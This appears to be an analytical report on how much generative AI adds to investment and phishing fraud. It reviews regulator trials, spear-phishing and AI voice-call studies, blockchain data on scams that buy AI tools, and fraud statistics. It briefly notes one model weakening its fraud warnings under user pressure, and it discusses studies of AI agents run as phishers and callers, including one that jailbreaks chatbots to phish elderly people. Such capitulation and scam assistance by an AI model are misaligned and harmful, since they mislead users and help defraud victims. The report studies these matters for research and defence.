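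The main list of findings in the original document describes the rise as 9 percentage points, after adjusting for age and other characteristics, and then, in a misprint, as a "2% increase". The correct figure, 22%, appears elsewhere in the same document, in the web version of the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, and in the press release, *OSC research finds AI-enhanced scams pose significant risk to investors*. The appendix also swaps the shares of investors and non-investors. The group averages add up only if investors made up 58% of the sample, as the main text says.

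### Fewer warning signs or more appeal

Participants had to invest all $10,000, so someone who saw no difference between the six posts and split the money evenly would have put $5,000 into scams. People who saw the conventional scams put in $639 less than that, which suggests that some noticed something wrong. People who saw the AI-improved scams put in $328 more. By this comparison, about two-thirds of the $967 difference between the two groups comes from people no longer avoiding the scams and one-third from people preferring them.

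The even split is only a rough neutral point. The scams promised higher returns than the legitimate posts, so a person who suspected nothing might sensibly have put well over half the money into them. In that case, even the $328 could reflect a lack of suspicion more than any appeal AI added.

The results by financial knowledge, based on three test questions, point the same way.

| Participants | Conventional scams | AI-improved scams | Rise |
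|---|---|---|---|
| No correct answers | $5,104 | $5,789 | 13% |
| One correct | $5,106 | $5,589 | 9% |
| Two correct | $4,151 | $5,091 | 23% |
| Three correct | $3,930 | $5,379 | 37% |
| Non-investors | $4,629 | $5,208 | 13% |
| Investors | $4,156 | $5,410 | 30% |

The least knowledgeable participants put about half their money into the conventional scams, as if they couldn't tell them from the legitimate posts. Using AI to hide warning signs could make little difference to people who weren't noticing them. The most knowledgeable participants avoided the conventional scams but lost that advantage with the AI-improved versions. These groups are small, though, and the OSC didn't design the trial to compare them. If amounts varied as much among investors and non-investors as in the whole sample, the difference between the increases for those two groups is only about twice its standard error,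 which is borderline.

If the pattern is real, the 22% may overstate the effect of better posts on conversion. On a real feed, people who notice a clumsy scam scroll past it and never become leads. Those who reply probably resemble the less knowledgeable participants, for whom AI raised the amount by only about 10%. Polished posts might then raise the reply rate more than the share of leads who pay. Some of the extra leads would be the sceptics Herley described, who reply and later back out, so their value to the operator would depend on the cost of follow-up.

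The OSC argues that the effect could be greater in real life, where people have far more to lose than a small bonus. But people with real savings at stake may also take longer than five minutes and search for the company's name. A real feed also offers extra clues, such as a wrong link or angry comments. One strength of the trial is that it measured money, though simulated, rather than trust or clicks.

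### What the AI changed

The researchers changed each of the three scams differently. They used generative AI to correct the grammar and formatting of the ETF post and make it more persuasive. They replaced a post for an automated trading service with one for an AI-driven trading algorithm. For the cryptocurrency scam, they used a video generator to make a polished testimonial from a supposed industry expert. The published amounts combine all three posts, so nobody can tell from them which change brought in the extra money.

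Scammers could make two of these changes without generative AI. Mirror Trading International was already selling an imaginary AI trader in 2019, and any competent writer could have corrected the ETF post. The conventional posts contained deliberate errors, so the trial doesn't show what AI adds to a scam written by a skilled person. Before LLMs existed, Leuz and colleagues found that professional-looking share touts attracted more buyers.

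In a companion trial from the same month, the Ontario Securities Commission gave Canadians an investment suggestion from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. It found no significant difference in how closely they followed the suggestion, according to its *Investor research and reports*. The word "AI" may therefore add little to a scam's appeal by itself, but a suggestion about how to invest is quite different from a pitch for a secret algorithm that promises huge profits.

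The OSC considered it inappropriate to test deepfakes and cloned voices. *Short and Synthetically Distort* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on how retail investors react to deepfake financial news. Investors responded more strongly as the audio and video became more realistic. When asked to judge credibility, they could dismiss the cruder fakes but struggled with the realistic ones. These results suggest that a good deepfake could have increased the effect in the Ontario trial, although fake news about a company differs from a fake celebrity endorsement. The results also raise doubts about any protection that relies on telling people to look carefully.

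### The warning and the browser label

The advance warning was a post from a trusted source, such as a regulator, that showed an example of a scam and listed common signs. It cut the amount placed in AI-improved scams by $557, or 10%. The browser label, a simulated plug-in that marked posts as medium or high risk, cut it by $1,646, or 31%. The 95% intervals, calculated as before, are 4% to 16% for the warning and 24% to 37% for the label.

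The warning offset a little more than half of the extra money that AI had drawn into the scams. With the label, participants put less money into AI scams than into unlabelled conventional ones. The protections did less to stop people from investing in scams altogether, as the share who put money into at least one fell by 4% with the warning and 18% with the label. Many participants evidently responded by investing less, which would be a weak defence against a call centre that wants only a first deposit of $250 before a closer takes over.

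The label also had an unrealistic advantage because the imaginary plug-in caught every scam. A real plug-in would miss some. The OSC cites research on political misinformation in which people trusted unlabelled posts more when other posts had labels, so a missed scam could look safer than it would have without the plug-in.

False alarms could also cost honest companies money. The plug-in flagged one legitimate post as medium risk, along with the three scams. The four flagged posts received $4,739 per person, of which $3,682 went to the scams, so the legitimate post received about $1,057. That is less than the average scam received ($1,227) and well under half of what each unflagged legitimate post received ($2,631). The flagged investment may have been the least popular of the three legitimate ones anyway, but the gap is large enough to worry an honest company.

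Because participants had to invest the full amount, any money that the warning kept out of scams went into legitimate posts. Outside the trial, a warning might put people off investing altogether. An American experiment by Jeremy Burke and colleagues let people respond to each offer separately. A short lesson made them less willing to invest in fraudulent offers and had a much smaller effect on legitimate ones, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. But six months later, people who had seen the lesson only once were no better at spotting fraud. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) report in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* that the effect lasted at least three months only if people received a reminder. Ontario's participants saw the warning minutes before they invested, so the 10% is probably close to the most a single warning of this kind can achieve.

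### Chatbots against human advisers

Nobody appears to have repeated the Ontario comparison of conventional and AI-improved scams. In the OSC's later trading simulation, "finfluencers", people who give financial tips on social media, significantly affected how participants traded, but the experiment didn't compare AI-made posts with human ones.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the closest later trial, which included the human comparison that the Ontario trial lacked. The online experiment ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people. Investors decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers with different fees. Both funds tracked the same invented index, so for any given amount, one provider paid more whatever the market did.

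Some investors chose alone, while others first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or to a human adviser, each of which had instructions or a financial incentive to promote one provider. In one version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's "bank", and investors knew that another participant could profit from their choice.

| Adviser | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it |
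|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 63.7% |
| Untrained person | 51.2% | 80.1% |
| Professional financial adviser | 61.6% | 82.2% |
| Chatbot | 65.6% | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot | 64.8% | 90.0% |

(With no adviser, the two columns simply show how people chose on their own.)

The bank's chatbot got 27% more people to choose the worse fund than untrained advisers did, but its lead over the professionals was only about three percentage points. The difference between the two chatbots combined and the professionals was not statistically significant, though only 200 investors talked to a professional, too few to settle which was better. If fraud works the same way, an operator would gain more persuasion by replacing a novice opener with a chatbot than by replacing an experienced closer. Persuasion also took little conversation, since investors most often sent the chatbot just one message.

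As in Ontario, doing well unaided gave people little protection. Among those who put at least two-thirds of their income into the fund, 88% picked the better provider on their own, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

This wasn't a fraud, however, and the stakes were tiny. For someone who had invested the maximum, the worse fund paid only about 2% less than the better one. Persuading someone to accept slightly higher fees is much easier than getting them to send their savings to a stranger. Investors also had to pick one of the two funds, so the experiment shares the Ontario trial's weakness that nobody could refuse.

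### When people can say no

Estimates of how many people would accept a fraudulent offer vary greatly with the question asked. In *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) asked 1,004 American adults whether they would invest in something that guaranteed a risk-free return of 25% a year for five years. About 21% said definitely and another 42% said probably. Respondents had no money at stake, and some may have assumed for the purposes of the question that the guarantee was real.

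Investors were more willing than non-investors (72% versus 52%). In Ontario, investors invested less than non-investors in the clumsy conventional scams but slightly more in the AI-improved ones. One explanation for both results is that experienced investors notice poor presentation more readily than impossible returns. If so, better writing would remove the clue they rely on.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, found that people accepted fraudulent offers much less often when advising someone else. The 1,201 participants could decline to endorse an investment, and they endorsed fraudulent ones 13–14% of the time. People may be more cautious when advising than when investing, or the frauds may have been easier to recognise. Neither experiment varied whether AI had written the offer, so they can't show how much of the 22% would remain if people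 could keep their money.

Powdthavee also asked seven LLMs about the same investments, and none endorsed a fraud at first. When the supposed investor pushed back, the models withdrew their warnings in at most 8% of cases, compared with 16–26% for people. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened sharply under pressure, but Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. An LLM could therefore do the job of Ontario's hypothetical plug-in fairly well, if the investor thought to ask it. However, the models endorsed only 44% of the legitimate investments, compared with 78% for people.

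## Phishing and phone-call trials and the cost of automated contact

The Ontario trial measured how much pretend money better posts attracted, but not the cost of reaching each person. Phishing trials, which test messages or calls that trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, are among the few that measure both response and cost. None of the phishing trials described here offered an investment, but they can help estimate two terms in the profit equation, the cost per contact and the follow-up cost.

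### The 2024 trial of AI-written emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing (phishing tailored to the recipient). They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

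| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The AI emails clearly drew more clicks than the generic email, but it is much less certain that they did as well as the experts' email. The groups were so small that the true click rate for AI could be as much as 28 percentage points above or below the experts' rate. The experts also wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI looked up each person and wrote to them individually.

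The researchers took about 34 minutes to research and write to each person by hand. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage they used for a low-cost operator, that comes to $3.10 per person, compared with about four cents for the AI.

To estimate profit, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack earned $136 and that 2.35% of clicks led to money, which made a click worth about $3.20. They used 2.35%, the median conversion rate in legitimate online marketing, because they found no credible figure for fraud. On these assumptions, a low-wage operator would make about $95 an hour with AI and lose $2 an hour with the experts' email. Building the AI system would cost about $16,000, which the operator would recover after targeting about 10,200 people, or about 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to money.

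This comparison is too favourable to AI because it counts half an hour of labour for every copy of the experts' email, although all 24 recipients got the same text. If the half hour is divided among them, the experts' email earns about $77 an hour. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email would work less well on a larger and more varied group, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. They also left out the time needed to get money from someone who clicks, and say their profit estimates are therefore probably too high.

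Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The results are for 2024 models.

### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a trial, run with Reuters, in which 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California each received one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% across the 268 emails sent. The paper calls these people "compromised", but clicking only took them to a page that explained the study.

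Emails from Meta AI drew eight clicks out of 91, while emails from GPT and DeepSeek drew none out of 73. This is weak evidence of which chatbot is most persuasive. The trial used only nine different emails (Reuters, republished by Carrier Management, 2025), so one or two tempting offers could explain the gap.

The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show what AI added. We also can't conclude from the 11% that older people are harder to fool than the students in the earlier trial, because the emails were not tailored in the same way. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. One of those who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

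### Field tests inside universities

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 staff at a German university. AI wrote personalised emails to staff it could find public information about. A researcher wrote personalised emails by hand for 100 people, and the rest received a generic email.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
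|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Both generic emails, only staff with public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |

(The published rate for the first row is 10.0%, which includes emails that never arrived.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures include a selection effect. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who clicked on them less often than colleagues who did have such information.

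The last row allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers chose those recipients at random from the staff who had public information. Among them, personalisation by AI raised the click rate by a factor of 1.8, with a 95% interval of about 1.25 to 2.5. Some of that increase may come from the emails' topics, since the human-written generic message was a password reset much like those in earlier training exercises, while the personalised ones were about topics such as conferences and collaborations.

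Other features of the test may have lowered the click rate. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that ran on their own computers. Better models might come closer to the researcher's 24%. More information about the target didn't help. Staff with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the AI's personalised emails, about half the rate of other staff. The emails sent to them used fewer details from their profiles, apparently because the models paraphrased more when given more information.

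The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 29 cents per click. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, which at $5.47 an hour would cost 64 cents, or about $2.60 per click. An operator with a limited list of targets might still prefer hand-written emails. Switching to them from AI emails costs about $4.40 per extra click, which is worth paying if clicks often lead to large payments. Switching from generic emails to personalised AI ones costs only about 66 cents per extra click.

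*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier field test of emails that seem to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. The test also measured what people did after clicking.

| Author | Sent | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 702 | 71 (10.1%) | 25 (3.6%) |
| AI | 684 | 87 (12.7%) | 35 (5.1%) |

AI did slightly better on both measures, but either difference could easily be due to chance. About 38% of the people who clicked then entered data.

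### Automated phone calls

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested an AI system that holds phone conversations. They tried five kinds of scam, such as taking money from a bank account, and ran each five times. The system succeeded in nine of the 25 runs (36%), with rates from 20% to 60% depending on the scam. A successful run cost between 12 cents and $2.51, and less than 75 cents on average. Many of the failures happened because the system misheard the other person.

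A run counted as successful if the system completed the whole task on a real website or app, such as transferring money. A researcher played a credulous victim who handed over whatever the system asked for. The 36% success rate therefore measures how often the software could carry out the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether an AI system could persuade people to disclose information over the phone. They hired 240 people online to play a company secretary, gave them invented company information, and had the system call each of them three times. In one of the calls, the system tried to obtain something confidential, such as a password, and succeeded with 124 people (52%). The rate was 77% among those who had received no warning about confidential information and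 33% among those who had received the strongest warning.

The secretaries had no money or real secrets at risk, and some may have thought being helpful was part of the job. After learning the callers were AI, 82% said they had realised this immediately or within a few exchanges. Many evidently gave away the information anyway, so an AI caller doesn't always have to pass as human. But sharing an imaginary password with a machine is very different from trusting it with savings. Neither study compared the software with a human caller.

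The confidential-information calls lasted just under two minutes and cost 39 cents each on average, or between 50 cents and $1.16 per successful call. That is about $12.70 per hour of conversation, 72% of which was for the synthetic voice. The leaked records from the Georgian call centre contain just over three hours of recorded calls per paying client. At the same hourly rate, software could make those calls for about $40 per client, compared with average takings of $5,700.

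Text conversations now cost far less than this. In Squire's marketplace experiment, four of the ten current models played both buyer and seller for less than half a cent per payment. Speech technology has also advanced since these two studies, and Squire notes that the hacker conference DEF CON now regularly holds an AI version of its phone-scam contest. The 2024 figures are therefore best read as an early estimate of what automated calls cost and can do.

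### The measured costs in the profit equation

The invented fraud lost $30,000 when contact cost 50 cents per person and follow-up cost $100 per lead. A personalised AI email costs about four cents, based on three cents for writing and Heiding and colleagues' estimate of one cent for sending. Ten automated calls to a lead would cost $3.90. Ten calls is realistic because the Georgian centre made about 160 calls per paying client and roughly one lead in 14 paid, which works out to about 11 calls per lead.

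| Change to the invented fraud | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| None | −$30,000 |
| Contact costs 4 cents | +$16,000 |
| Follow-up costs $3.90 | +$66,100 |
| Both | +$112,100 |

Automating the follow-up is worth about twice as much as automating the first contact. With follow-up at $3.90 and first contact still at 50 cents, the operator would make slightly more profit than before even if the software were so much less persuasive that 13 of the 20 paying victims were lost.

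When a fraud earns more per lead, a smaller drop in conversion is enough to wipe out the savings from replacing salespeople with software. The larger call-centre network had $450 to $490 per lead left after fees and commissions. If wages took $180 of that, replacing the staff with software would no longer raise profits once conversion fell by a little over a third.

The saving on first contact is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on emails bringing in as many leads, of the same quality, as whatever the operator was paying 50 cents for. At four cents per email and a 1% response rate, a lead would cost $4. The call centres in the leak paid about $70 per lead, even though generic bulk email had been cheap for decades. They may have found that people who answered an advert and left a phone number were much more likely to invest than people who clicked on an email.

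### From a click to a deposit

Clicking a link takes a second and requires no money. To be defrauded, an investment victim must then leave contact details, answer the phone, believe the story and make a first deposit, and the operator earns much only if the victim sends more. People can drop out at every stage, and those who clicked only because the email was better may be the most likely to do so.

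Suppose an operator sends 100,000 emails and gets the click rates seen at the German university, 5.9% for generic emails and 10.4% for personalised ones. Suppose also that 40% of those who click the generic email leave their details, close to the 38% who entered data in the lateral phishing test. As in the invented fraud, 2% of these leads pay an average of $10,000, and laundering takes 30% of the money. The same people click the personalised email, plus 4,500 others who are half as likely to leave their details and, if they do, half as likely to pay.

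| | Generic | Personalised by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5,900 | 10,400 | +76% |
| Leads | 2,360 | 3,260 | +38% |
| Paying victims | 47 | 56 | +19% |
| Takings | $472,000 | $562,000 | +19% |
| Profit if follow-up costs $100 per lead | $93,400 | $63,400 | −32% |
| Profit if follow-up costs $3.90 per lead | $320,200 | $376,700 | +18% |

(Profits are before fixed costs and assume one cent per generic email and four cents per personalised one.)

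Clicks rise by 76%, but takings rise by only 19%. If follow-up costs $100 per lead, profit falls, because the 900 extra leads cost $90,000 to follow up and bring in $63,000 after laundering. If automated calls can do the follow-up for $3.90 per lead without losing victims, the extra leads are profitable.

The assumption that the extra people are half as committed is invented and may be too pessimistic. In the lateral phishing test, 40% of those who clicked on an AI-written email entered data, compared with 35% for human-written ones, so there was no sign of a drop at that step. If the extra people behaved like the others, profit at $100 per lead would rise by 74% instead of falling by 32%. None of these trials followed people as far as a payment, so we can't tell from them which outcome is closer to the truth.

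## Crypto scams that buy AI tools and the gap in their takings

Unlike the phishing and phone trials, blockchains (public ledgers of cryptocurrency transfers) show actual payments to scammers and sometimes what the scammers bought. In the January 2026 Chainalysis comparison mentioned earlier, which used these records, scams with visible links to sellers of AI tools took about 4.5 times as much as other scams.

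### The market for scam tools

Scammers can buy most of what they need from Chinese-language sellers, many of them on Telegram, and pay in cryptocurrency. Burns Koven (2026), head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* that the goods include social media profiles, mass-texting tools, lists of potential victims, fake investment platforms and AI software. Much of the trade goes through "guarantee services" such as Huione and Xinbi, which advertise the sellers and hold payments in escrow. After the US Treasury cut Huione off from the American financial system, its guarantee service effectively closed, but its sellers moved to other platforms.

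Asia Times reports prices of $20 to $50 for phishing kits and related services. One seller, Lighthouse, received more than 7,000 deposits in three years, totaling about $1.5 million, or roughly $210 each. Scammers used its software to send Americans fake demands for road tolls. Gary Warner of the security firm DarkTower was tracking eight major Chinese-language groups on Telegram, each with several sellers of phishing services.

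### How Chainalysis made the comparison

Chainalysis identifies wallets that belong to scams and wallets that belong to sellers. It classed a scam as AI-linked if the scam's wallets had paid a known Chinese seller of face-swap software, deepfake tools or LLMs. The comparison group contained scams with no such visible payment.

| Measure | AI-linked scams | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
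| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Mean transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The testimony doesn't give the number of scams in either group, how long they lasted or their median total takings. These details matter because a few huge frauds can dominate a mean. If the AI-linked group contained 50 scams, for example, one that took $100 million would add $2 million to the mean.

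Burns Koven also reports that 76% of the AI-linked scams were in the "high-value/high-volume quadrant", meaning they had high daily takings and many daily transfers. That figure is hard to interpret without the share for other scams. If the dividing lines were medians and the busiest scams also earned the most, close to half of all scams would be in that quadrant.

The comparison also covers scams other than investment fraud. Romance-baiting and high-yield investment programmes, which promise implausible returns, bring in the most money, but Chainalysis also tracks scams that impersonate companies and public bodies. Part of the gap could therefore arise because the scams that buy AI tools are a different mix of types from those that don't.

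### More transfers, but not larger ones

If scams in both groups lasted equally long, nine times the transfers and 4.5 times the money would make the average transfer to an AI-linked scam half as large as the average transfer to another scam.

The daily figures, however, suggest that transfers were about the same size in both groups, because AI-linked scams took in 9.3 times as much per day on nine times as many transfers. This is only a rough check, since it mixes a median with a mean. For the daily figures and the totals per scam both to hold, the AI-linked scams must have lasted about half as long as the others. If payments to both groups averaged $2,764, Chainalysis's mean for all scams in 2025, an AI-linked scam would have taken 33 days to collect $3.2 million, and another scam 67 days to collect $719,000. AI-linked scams may have been newer, or their operators may have changed wallets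 more often, which could make one long operation look like several short ones.

Neither calculation suggests that AI-linked scams got much more money per transfer. Burns Koven argues that the extra transfers indicate AI is helping scammers reach and manage more victims, and that the extra money suggests it is making the larger scams more persuasive. But the extra money could all come from the extra transfers. She gives no figure for transfer size for AI tools, though she reports that transfers were about four times the usual size for phishing kits and about twice the usual size for social media accounts bought in bulk.

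The number of transfers also can't show the conversion rate, because Chainalysis didn't count the people who were contacted but paid nothing. The Next Web still concludes from the same figures that AI-linked operations reached more people and converted more of them. Even the number of victims may be impossible to infer, since one person can pay many times.

### Size as an alternative explanation

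If large gangs buy more tools, a selection effect alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose a large gang takes $5 million and a small one $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If large gangs make up 60% of the AI buyers but only 5% of the other scammers, the buyers will average $3.2 million and the others $725,000, almost exactly as Chainalysis found.

Burns Koven's figures for other tools make this explanation more plausible. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. The testimony doesn't define "effective", so these ratios may not be directly comparable with the 4.5. Still, they are probably this large because many scams without visible purchases are tiny, and those that buy tools are already established businesses. It's hard to believe that a $50 kit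 could turn a $1,000 scam into a $688,000 one.

Chainalysis is also more likely to notice purchases by large operations. Suppose it recognises one in ten payments to AI sellers. A scam that buys once has a 10% chance of entering the AI-linked group, while one that buys ten times has a 65% chance. Even if every scam used AI, frequent buyers would be overrepresented in the group with visible purchases.

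The payments also don't show what scammers did with the tools. An operator can use face-swap software to fool a victim on a video call or to open an account in a false name. Socure, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, estimates that defeating a standard identity check costs about $20 and takes 30 minutes, according to The Next Web. Cheaper false accounts might reduce what an operator loses to laundering (m in the profit equation) without making the scam more persuasive.

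### AI users in the comparison group

Scammers can use free AI tools or pay for them by card, and Chainalysis would see neither on a blockchain. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI tools through traditional payment channels. The comparison group therefore contains an unknown number of AI users.

If AI does increase takings, these hidden users make the gap look smaller than the true effect. Suppose AI multiplies a scam's takings by r, a share s of the comparison group also uses it, and the groups are otherwise alike. Then

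observed ratio = r ÷ (1 − s + s × r)

| Share of comparison group using AI (s) | AI effect needed to produce the observed gap (r) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 5.4 times |
| 10% | 7.2 times |
| 20% | 32 times |
| 23% or more | impossible |

The last row follows from the averages. The comparison group's mean, $719,000, is 22.5% of the AI-linked group's. If 23% of the comparison group earned as much on average as the AI-linked scams, those scams alone would push the group's mean above $719,000.

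All 34 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, though Chainalysis's data include many scams run outside compounds. If even a quarter of the comparison group used AI to the same effect, AI couldn't explain the whole gap. The gap could still reflect the effect of the specialised tools if they are much more useful than ChatGPT, but it wouldn't measure what AI in general adds to fraud.

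### How "revenue" became "profit"

The $3.2 million and $719,000 are money received before the operator has paid for staff, adverts or laundering, so the gap in profit may be smaller or larger than the 4.5-fold gap in revenue. Suppose an ordinary scam spends 60% of its $719,000 and keeps $288,000. An AI-linked scam that spends 80% of its $3.2 million on a larger staff and more adverts keeps $640,000, or 2.2 times as much. If it spends only 40%, it keeps $1.92 million, or 6.7 times as much.

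Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* correctly reported the finding as 4.5 times the revenue. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* called AI-enabled scams 4.5 times "more profitable" and attributed this to Chainalysis's blog post, so the error may have started there.

The claim then spread beyond cryptocurrency. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March, estimates that AI-enabled financial fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without AI. Its footnote cites only the Chainalysis post. The accompanying press release presented the figure as a key finding about fraud in general and gave no source. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* then reported it as something "investigators believe". By then, a reader could easily have taken the figure for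 a police finding based on many cases.

In June, Chainalysis repeated the figure in a post about approval phishing, in which scammers trick people into giving them access to their crypto wallets. AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale* again called the AI scams "more profitable". None of these publications added evidence, so they all rely on the same comparison from January.

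Chainalysis sells an AI-based fraud detection service, Alterya, and Burns Koven's testimony recommends that Congress have regulators encourage the use of such technology. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for the firm to publish the details others would need to check them.

### Estimates of total scam revenue

When Chainalysis published its estimate for 2025, it had traced at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency to scams that year. It expected the total to exceed $17 billion as it identified more scam wallets and added their past payments. According to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025), the company's estimates of each year's total illicit activity had grown by an average of 25% by the next annual report since 2020. A 25% increase would bring the $14 billion to $17.5 billion.

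The higher figure was therefore a projection, but Garcia (2026), in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, reported it as money already stolen. The heading in Burns Koven's testimony, "$17B stolen in 2025", could lead readers to make the same mistake. In June, Chainalysis still reported a total of at least $14 billion, according to AMBCrypto.

The revisions also affect how fast fraud appears to be growing. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and later raised it to $12 billion. (Infosecurity Magazine gives $13 billion.)

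| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | $9.9 billion | $14 billion | 41% |
| Revised (2024) or projected (2025) | $12 billion | $17 billion | 42% |

The first estimate for 2025 is only 17% higher than the revised one for 2024, and this is apparently the figure in the PYMNTS headline. PYMNTS also attributes the increase to AI scams in that headline, but Chainalysis compared takings per operation, which doesn't show how much of the total came from scams that used AI.

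Over the same year, the mean payment to a scam rose from $782 to $2,764. If the averages and totals cover the same transfers, dividing the totals by these averages gives about 15 million payments in 2024 and 5 million in 2025. AI-linked scams, by contrast, received many more transfers than other scams, with no clear sign that the transfers were larger. The rise in the average payment is therefore poor evidence that AI tools caused the growth in takings.

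### TRM Labs' figures

*TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, from Chainalysis's competitor TRM Labs, gives a much higher total, estimating that about $35 billion went to fraud schemes in 2025. The two firms' estimates for 2024 were close. Thomson Reuters compared them with a total based on complaints to the FBI, and its percentages implied about $9.9 billion for Chainalysis and $10.7 billion for TRM. TRM's total more than tripled the next year, while Chainalysis's first estimate rose by 41%. These can't both be accurate measures of how fast fraud grew, and much of the difference probably comes from which wallets each firm has identified and what it counts as fraud.

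TRM also observed a rise of nearly 500% in AI-enabled scam activity over a year, according to The Next Web. Its index of AI adoption in crypto crime stood at 54 out of 100 in August 2026, up 40% in a year and driven mainly by scams, according to The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026). The score is not the percentage of crypto criminals who use AI, and neither measure shows how much more money a scam makes with it.

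In 2025 testimony to a US House committee, Redbord, of TRM Labs, described most AI-enabled fraud as "emerging", the stage at which people direct LLMs and deepfake tools. The interviews with compound workers fit this description. TRM Labs argues that AI-enabled fraud grows with computing power rather than with headcount, as fraud run by people does. But if people are still directing the tools, a scam that receives nine times as many transfers may do so because it has more staff.

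### Separating the effect of AI from that of size

Chainalysis may already have the data for a better test, which would compare each scam's daily takings before and after its first visible payment to an AI seller. Operators may buy AI while also hiring and spending more on adverts, so the firm would need a comparison group of scams that were the same size, had been growing at the same rate and bought something else at about the same time.

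Suppose the daily takings of scams that buy AI rise from $2,000 to $5,000, while those of similar scams that buy phone lists rise from $2,000 to $4,000. The AI buyers end up only 25% ahead of the phone-list buyers, although a before-and-after comparison alone would suggest that AI raised takings by 150%. Even the 25% figure could be misleading if the operators who chose AI were more capable, or if the other scams were using ChatGPT.

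If a seller of AI tools shut down suddenly, that would provide another test, since its customers wouldn't have chosen the timing. If their takings fell while those of similar scams held steady, the tools were probably helping. The closure of Huione's guarantee service is a less suitable test, because its sellers moved elsewhere and scammers had also used Huione to launder money.

Holidays could help show how much a scam depends on its staff. Since about 2022, Chainalysis has found that payments to romance-baiting scams drop during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven uses this as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play a large part in these scams. If LLMs ran most of the conversations, payments to AI-linked scams should fall less than payments to other scams. A similar fall in both groups would suggest that AI-linked scams still rely on people, at least for the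 final request for money or for laundering it.

Blockchain data would still leave out most of an operator's costs. Seized records could show wages, advertising costs, the numbers of staff, leads and victims, and when each team started using AI. If an operator had introduced it in some teams before others, investigators could compare profit per lead between teams working for the same gang with the same scripts and launderers.

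## What police and regulators count as AI-related loss

Police and regulators count investment fraud mainly from victims' reports. Victims usually know how much they sent and what the fraudster told them, but they seldom know what software the fraudster used. Official figures for AI-related loss therefore depend on what victims noticed or suspected.

### The FBI's AI tag

The FBI received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. It tagged 4,356 of them (6%) as AI-related, and these accounted for $632 million, or about 7% of the losses.

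A complaint gets the AI tag if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The FBI describes its tags in general as recording the tools used to commit a crime, but the AI tag doesn't require evidence that the operator used AI.

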